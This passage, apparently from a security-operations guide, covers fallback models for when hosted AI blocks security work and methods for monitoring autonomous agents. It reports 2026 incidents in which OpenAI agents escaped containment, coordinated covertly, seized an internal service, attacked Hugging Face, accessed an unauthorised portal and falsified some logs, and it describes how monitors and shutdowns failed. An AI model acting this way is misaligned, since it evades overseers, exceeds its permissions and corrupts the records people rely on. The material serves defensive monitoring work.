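Gemma 4 31B, for example, takes about 62 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Compressed to 4 bits, it takes about 16 GB and fits on a single 24 GB graphics card with some room for the input text, though compression can make its answers worse. An open-weight model with 700 billion parameters takes about 700 GB at 8 bits and needs a server with roughly eight 141 GB data-centre chips.

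At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the larger server costs $24 an hour. Renting it all month would cost about $17,300, while renting it only for a five-day incident would cost $2,880. The cheaper plan works only if a server is available when the incident starts. A sensible compromise for many teams is to keep a small model always ready and have a tested script that starts the larger one if they can rent a server.

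Speed also matters, because a model that answers a short test question quickly may still be too slow for a large log. The Hugging Face log had about 17,600 recorded actions. If each took 1,000 tokens and the server processed 2,000 tokens a second, one pass would take almost two and a half hours, and an agent that reread everything ten times would need about a day. The token count and processing speed are assumed, so a team should measure the real ones on its own server.

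A bigger model isn't necessarily a better fallback. AIDA, the triage system described earlier, did much better with a small open-weight model than with one about 13 times larger. A team considering a model altered to refuse less should test it against the original on the same work.

When a security team runs a model in-house, it also has no provider watching for misuse. If someone steals an analyst's password and uses the model to write malware, nobody outside the organisation will notice. The team needs to restrict who can use the model, log requests to it and have someone read the log.

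Automatic rerouting lets a team use the better hosted model for most of its work. Software sends each request to the hosted model and checks why the response stopped. If the provider blocked the response, the software sends the same evidence to the team's own model and labels the answer with that model's name.

When the work returns to the hosted model, the software should pass only the findings, such as file names and network addresses, so that the attack code doesn't trigger the classifier again. The raw evidence can stay in the team's case file.

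Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the hosted model blocks 3% of requests and an investigation needs 50. If the fallback handles four out of five blocked requests correctly, the share of investigations with at least one unanswered request falls from 78% to about 26%. A person would still have something to read in those investigations.

Rerouting also lets an attacker influence which model reads the evidence. An attacker could add text to a file that reliably triggers the provider's classifier and so sends the file to the fallback model, which may be easier to fool. The fallback should have no more power to act than the hosted model, and its verdict on a rerouted file should never be enough to close a case.

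Twenty organisations sharing a model on the always-ready server would each pay about $860 a month, plus a share of the staff costs. But organisations in one industry often use the same software, so a single attack could hit many of them at once, and the server can handle only a few investigations at a time. The operator would also hold logs from every member, making it an attractive target. And the group couldn't simply share one member's verified access, because OpenAI forbids passing Daybreak to third parties and Anthropic requires approval for work on other organisations' systems.

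For most small teams, verified access is a better first step than an open-weight model because it needs no new hardware and covers better models. An open-weight model is still worth adding as a fallback because the provider can block approved work or withdraw access. Anthropic, for instance, reserves the right to withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### A preparation plan for a team of five

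Suppose a regional hospital has a five-person SOC that uses a Claude agent to triage alerts and has no special access. The team could prepare in about a month.

In the first week, the account's owner applies for Defense Access, since only one person may apply for the organisation. The hospital's privacy officer reviews the data-retention terms. The team sets up phishing-resistant login and replaces the agent's API key with short-lived credentials. A second application, to Daybreak Blue, gives the team another option if the two providers block different things. If a service requires a physical key or recovery code, the team keeps a spare where the person on call can get it at night.

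While the team waits, it collects 60 real samples from past incidents and attack exercises: 20 ordinary logs, 20 logs with attack commands, and 20 malicious scripts or files. It stores them on an isolated machine, replaces any real passwords and patient details, and gives the agent no way to run the files or contact an outside address. It leaves the attack code intact, because cleaning it up would remove what triggers a block.

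The test should wait for the approval and run in a separate workspace. Sending dozens of malicious files through an ordinary account could look like misuse, and the hospital's daily triage might depend on that account.

The team then runs each item through the hosted model three times, since results can vary, and does the same with an open-weight model on its own machine. For every run, it records the model's version, the access tier, the time taken and whether the result was correct, wrong, vague, refused or blocked. If checking takes about ten minutes per item, one person will need around ten hours for each model.

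Suppose the hosted model is blocked at least once on nine of the 40 items that contain attack material, and the fallback explains seven of those nine correctly. The team then knows which two it would have to analyse by hand. It can check whether anyone on staff could do that at night and, if not, arrange in advance to call an outside specialist.

In the fourth week, the team rehearses switching to the fallback. Someone turns off the hosted model halfway through a practice investigation, without warning the others, and times how long they take to continue. If an analyst has to copy evidence out of an old chat or can't find the password for the fallback server, the team fixes that before the next exercise.

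The results go out of date quickly because providers change their models and rules. The team should repeat the test before it moves to a new model and whenever the terms of its access change. It should also record refusals in daily work alongside the test results, noting the time lost and whether an intruder still had access. If a block looks like a mistake, the team can report it to the provider. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time and a short description with sensitive details removed, which the record would already contain.

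## Monitoring agents that act continuously and at high volume

Once the hospital in the last example has arranged access and tested a fallback, its triage agent can run overnight while all five analysts sleep, but someone still has to notice if it goes wrong. Because the agent operates continuously and can run in many copies at once, a single mistake can affect hundreds of alerts before anyone reads one.

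### What each kind of monitoring can see

A team supervising its own agent has very different evidence than a team that finds a stranger's agent on its servers, or a provider looking at how customers use its models.

| Who is monitoring | What they can see | What they usually can't see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security team, watching its own defensive agents | Instructions, searches, actions, results and permissions | Changes the provider makes to the model | The agent itself |
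| A team detecting someone else's agents | Traces on its own systems, such as logins, requests and edits | The agents' owner, instructions and true number | The agents' access to those systems |
| A provider, watching customers' use | Prompts and responses, across many accounts if it keeps the data | Whether the user had permission, and any effects the agent doesn't report back to the model | A request or an account |

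In the July attack, Hugging Face had the traces on its servers and OpenAI had detailed records of the agents, but for days neither company knew the two were related.

People with no access to either company's records have also found OpenAI's agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 agent posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had never disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents left links to help each other with tasks. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times.

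A team watching for other people's agents has to look at content and timing as well as volume. Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki are easy to spot once somebody looks, but thirty edits between May and July are easy to miss, and someone would have to read them to see that they were notes between agents.

The team also can't count on a prompt warning from the agents' owner. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found this in a review on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

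### What constant, parallel action changes

If an organisation's agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewers would receive 1,000 false flags a day. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, while a typical SOC has between two and ten staff in total. Two people working full-time on flags could review 96 a day, so the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 actions. Because harmful actions are rare, most flags would be false, as most SOC alerts are.

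Speed causes a separate problem, because an agent keeps working while people decide what to do:

actions let through = actions per hour × hours of delay

On its busiest day, the Hugging Face attack ran at 320 actions an hour. At that pace, a 30-minute delay lets 160 more actions through. If a team ran 20 agents at that pace and they all made the same mistake, the same delay would let 3,200 through.

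Steps that are harmless one at a time can also add up to harm. An agent allowed to isolate three laptops an hour can cut off 72 in a day without breaking its limit. In a small hospital, that could be most of the laptops on the wards. An agent might also write fifty exceptions to noisy detection rules, each reasonable on its own, that together could let an intruder log in from abroad without raising an alert.

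An agent that works quickly also repeats its errors quickly. The triage system AIDA takes 13 seconds per alert. At that speed, one agent would handle about 2,200 alerts in an eight-hour night, while an analyst who needed eight minutes for each would handle 60. If one rule produced 2% of the alerts and both misread it every time, the analyst would make about one mistake that night and the agent about 44.

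The alert queue can look normal the next morning even when something has gone wrong. Some failures, such as blocked steps and empty searches, may produce no error message, and a new version of the model may close alerts that the old version escalated.

The team can test for this by planting known attack alerts among the real ones, perhaps one an hour. If a change of model made the agent miss half of these alerts, the agent would have a 94% chance of missing at least one of the first four, so the team would probably know within four hours.

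### Five ways to monitor an agent

| Method | What it examines | What it catches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-level filter | One request or action before it runs | Actions that are harmful alone, such as deleting a backup | Misses harm spread over several steps |
| Review of action sequences | Everything an agent does in one session | Harmless-looking steps that add up | May reach a verdict after the damage |
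| Correlation | Many sessions, agents or accounts together | Divided tasks, stolen keys, unplanned cooperation | Needs stored data and reliable identities |
| Random sampling | A few complete sessions | Common mistakes that the other methods miss | Rarely finds a single serious event |
| Automatic limit with pre-authorised shutdown | Counts, such as laptops isolated per day | Runaway repetition, even when everyone is asleep | Can stop useful work, and allows any harm below the limit |

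A request-level filter is the only one of these that checks the content of every action before it takes effect. But at a million checks a day, even a very accurate filter produces many false flags.

Reviewing whole sequences of actions requires fewer judgements than reviewing each action. If the million actions came from 5,000 sessions of 200 actions each, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, reviewers would get 50 false flags a day. A session takes longer to read than one action, but at 30 minutes per session, reviewers would spend 25 hours a day on false flags instead of 167.

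That calculation assumes one verdict per session, at the end, when any damage has already happened. A monitor that judged each session ten times as it ran could step in earlier, but it would also have ten chances to flag the session wrongly. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 9.6% of sessions, or 478 a day, which would take 239 hours to review. Successive verdicts on the same session would mostly agree, so the real number should fall between 50 and 478. A team can lower the number by running the monitor only before consequential actions, such as a change to a firewall.

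Correlating sessions can reveal an operation that is spread across several of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report, in which attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A SOC can apply the same method to its own agents by checking, for instance, whether two that should work separately have started using the same files. This works only if every agent has its own account, because agents that share a key look like a single agent.

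Random sampling is the best check on the other methods, since it includes sessions that none of them flagged. If reviewers read 50 of the day's 5,000 sessions, they have a 63% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs in 100 sessions, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs in a single session. The team should therefore use sampling to estimate error rates, and rely on filters and limits to guard against rare disasters.

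An automatic limit, such as the cap on laptop isolations, works without any understanding of what the agent is trying to do. Pre-authorised shutdown means the people responsible have agreed beforehand that the software enforcing the limit, or any analyst on call, may stop the agent without asking. They also have to decide what happens after a shutdown. At the hospital, new alerts could go to the on-call analyst, and laptops the agent had already isolated could stay isolated until someone checked them. Without such a plan, an intruder could stop the night's triage by triggering the limit.

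### OpenAI's monitor for long sessions

OpenAI built a sequence monitor in 2026 after problems with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes sessions in which each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored it for limited use with new safeguards.

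The monitor checks the whole session record as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reads the record and decides whether the model may continue. A false alarm therefore interrupts only one session.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It published no miss rate or false-positive rate. The replays were also inexact, because the model didn't always repeat its earlier actions. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

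The severity ratings seem to understate how serious one of the misses was. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine, and only a timeout prevented damage. On a SOC's log server, a command like that could stop log collection. A team that grades its own monitor should consider what a missed action could have done as well as what it did.

OpenAI also has a system that monitors its internal coding agents. AINews reports that it rated the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and reviewed tens of millions of action sequences in about five months. Even 20 million would be more than 130,000 a day, far more than people could read. But a rating given after completion can't stop a session, and an agent may work for days before it finishes.

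### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, which requires someone to store the data. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. A system that analyses each exchange separately and then discards it would miss the connection. Many companies in regulated industries objected to leaving their data with Anthropic, so it designed a version that lets them store the data themselves. The public beta opened on 23 November.

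A customer keeps the prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the 30-day requirement still applies and that the cloud service's software does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. The software looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks, signs of stolen credentials and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

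When the monitoring system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the record gives the category of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses, so the customer can send it to a SIEM without copying sensitive material. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't open the conversations.

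Suppose a thief uses the hospital's API key in 40 short sessions, asking in one for a list of common server names and in another for help with a login script. A filter that checks each request separately might allow all 40. Software that analyzes the month's sessions together could detect that these 40 form one operation and that none resembles the hospital's usual work. The hospital's analysts, who know which sessions were theirs, could then revoke the key.

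To investigate the case, they would need to read what the thief asked. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the system stores its safety records in a protected form that the customer's own staff can't read directly, but Abdullahi describes staff reviewing the flagged transcripts. A SOC should find out which applies to its set-up before an incident occurs. It would be safer to keep its own log of each agent's work, with the transcript numbers, though this log wouldn't include sessions a thief ran from another machine.

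The safeguards also have gaps in coverage. Exame reports that they apply to requests through Anthropic's Messages API, the standard way for a program to call Claude, but don't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. A SOC that runs its triage agent on Managed Agents would need to monitor it another way.

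Anthropic has published no error rates for the system. False alarms could be especially common in a SOC because its agents handle malware and stolen passwords every day. The system isn't designed to check whether an agent closed the right alerts. Anthropic describes it as sending flags for people to act on, so the customer still needs its own way to stop an agent.

Separate storage may leave everyone else less protected. If a thief spreads an attack over keys stolen from ten companies, each company holds a tenth of the evidence, and Anthropic can't read any of it to connect the parts. The alerts Anthropic receives may reveal the link, but probably less often than full transcripts would.

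OpenAI is testing a similar compromise called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

More monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the results. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several warnings in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were working on cybersecurity tests and other tasks in environments meant to keep them apart, but had begun leaving each other messages through a shared internal service.

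| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission | The message board stayed in use |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents in a test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
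| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face six days after OpenAI found them in control of one of its own services. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

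People saw every one of these warnings and investigated in June and July, but they didn't understand what the warnings meant together. The June responders treated the scanning as part of a test, which it was, but the test was no longer contained. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't see the significance of the messages between agents.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. One person reading the board at 30 seconds an item would need more than 580 hours.

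The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyze, and had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from the company itself.

A reader of any one transcript might have seen only an agent struggling with a hard task. Comparing agents showed that they were working as a group. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A monitor could have raised the alarm without interpreting any messages, by counting how many supposedly separate agents were writing to the same place.

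Random sampling would probably have worked too. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If it launched 40,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 3%, and a random sample of 100 complete transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from those agents. Reviewers would still have had to recognise what they were reading, and a sample taken on the first evening, when only about 50 agents had joined, would probably have missed them.

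The records were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Sabin also reports that the agents could read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A SOC should therefore ensure that an agent cannot alter its own log or reach the system that monitors it.

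OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and to page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged can't confirm that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. That rule might have changed the outcome in June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real but let it continue.

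If each step took its full 30 minutes, an agent taking 320 actions an hour would take 320 actions before the pause. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company tested the claim on an attack it already understood and gave no false-positive rate. Paging the team earlier helps only if the person who responds stops the agents.

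### A stop that failed, and a backlog of incidents

The new arrangements were tested by a real incident on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot it was not supposed to reach. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

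The agent's actual pace isn't public, but at 320 actions an hour it would have taken about 96 actions before the acknowledgement and about 800 after it. Faster detection would have shortened the total time very little.

OpenAI then found earlier cases of the same kind whose severity its monitor had underestimated. Mediafax reports that in some alerts, the monitor had taken the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not reached the outside service, although its requests had gone out. The triage agents in ALERT-BENCH misread searches that returned no results in much the same way.

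*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts and incidents from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

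It's hard to tell from the number how often agents misbehave without knowing how many runs there were. Mills's sources say companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and 2% of a million runs would be 20,000 incidents. The only published rate in the article is for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. In those experiments it couldn't complete the task any other way, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary work.

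Reviewing a backlog of 20,000 incidents at one hour each would keep ten people busy for a year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" and had not been as fast as it would have liked. If a company with OpenAI's resources can't keep up with reviewing logs afterward, a five-person SOC can't either, so it has to decide in advance which few things to record and check.

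### What a team should record about its own agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that organisations keep activity logs, documentation of the system and its access, and information about the tools an agent uses, so that investigators can later work out what went wrong.

| Record | What to write down | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate account for each agent, the model and its version, the version of the instructions, and who or what started the task | Share of actions the team can trace to one agent and one task |
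| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do at the time, and which tools it used | Permissions that nobody has needed in the last month |
| Reversed decisions | Closed alerts that someone reopened, and containment that someone undid | Share reversed in a random sample, by detection rule and model version |
| Refusals and empty steps | Every refusal, block, switch of model, failed search and search with no results | Number per 1,000 steps, before and after each change of model |
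| Time to stop | When the first unwanted action happened, when the alert came, when a person responded and when the last action ended | Longest time in drills, as well as the average |

Separate software should write these records to storage that the agent can't change, and the team has to restrict who may read them.

Thirty days of logs may be too few. OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done to the Australian portal, and by then a 30-day log would have lost the whole episode. A reasonable compromise for a small team would be to keep the five records for six months and the bulky raw evidence for less time.

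The number of reversed decisions is easy to misread. If analysts recheck 200 closed alerts at random and reopen four, the agent's error rate on closures is about 2%. If they reopen four out of 2,000 only because users complained, the true rate could be much higher than 0.2%, since no one checked the rest. The number of reversals may also fall because people have stopped checking.

The team can measure time to stop only by running a drill. It might start a test agent on an isolated copy of the network, have it take a forbidden action, and measure the time from that action until the agent's last action ends. A second drill should repeat this with the automatic shutdown disabled, as happened to OpenAI, so that the on-call analyst has to revoke the agent's credentials or cut its connection by hand.

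The result shows which actions the agent can safely take at night. If the hospital could tolerate 40 unwanted actions and its agent took 320 an hour, it would have seven and a half minutes to stop the agent after the first unwanted action. An analyst woken by a phone call is unlikely to do that in time, so the shutdown has to be automatic or the agent has to work more slowly overnight.
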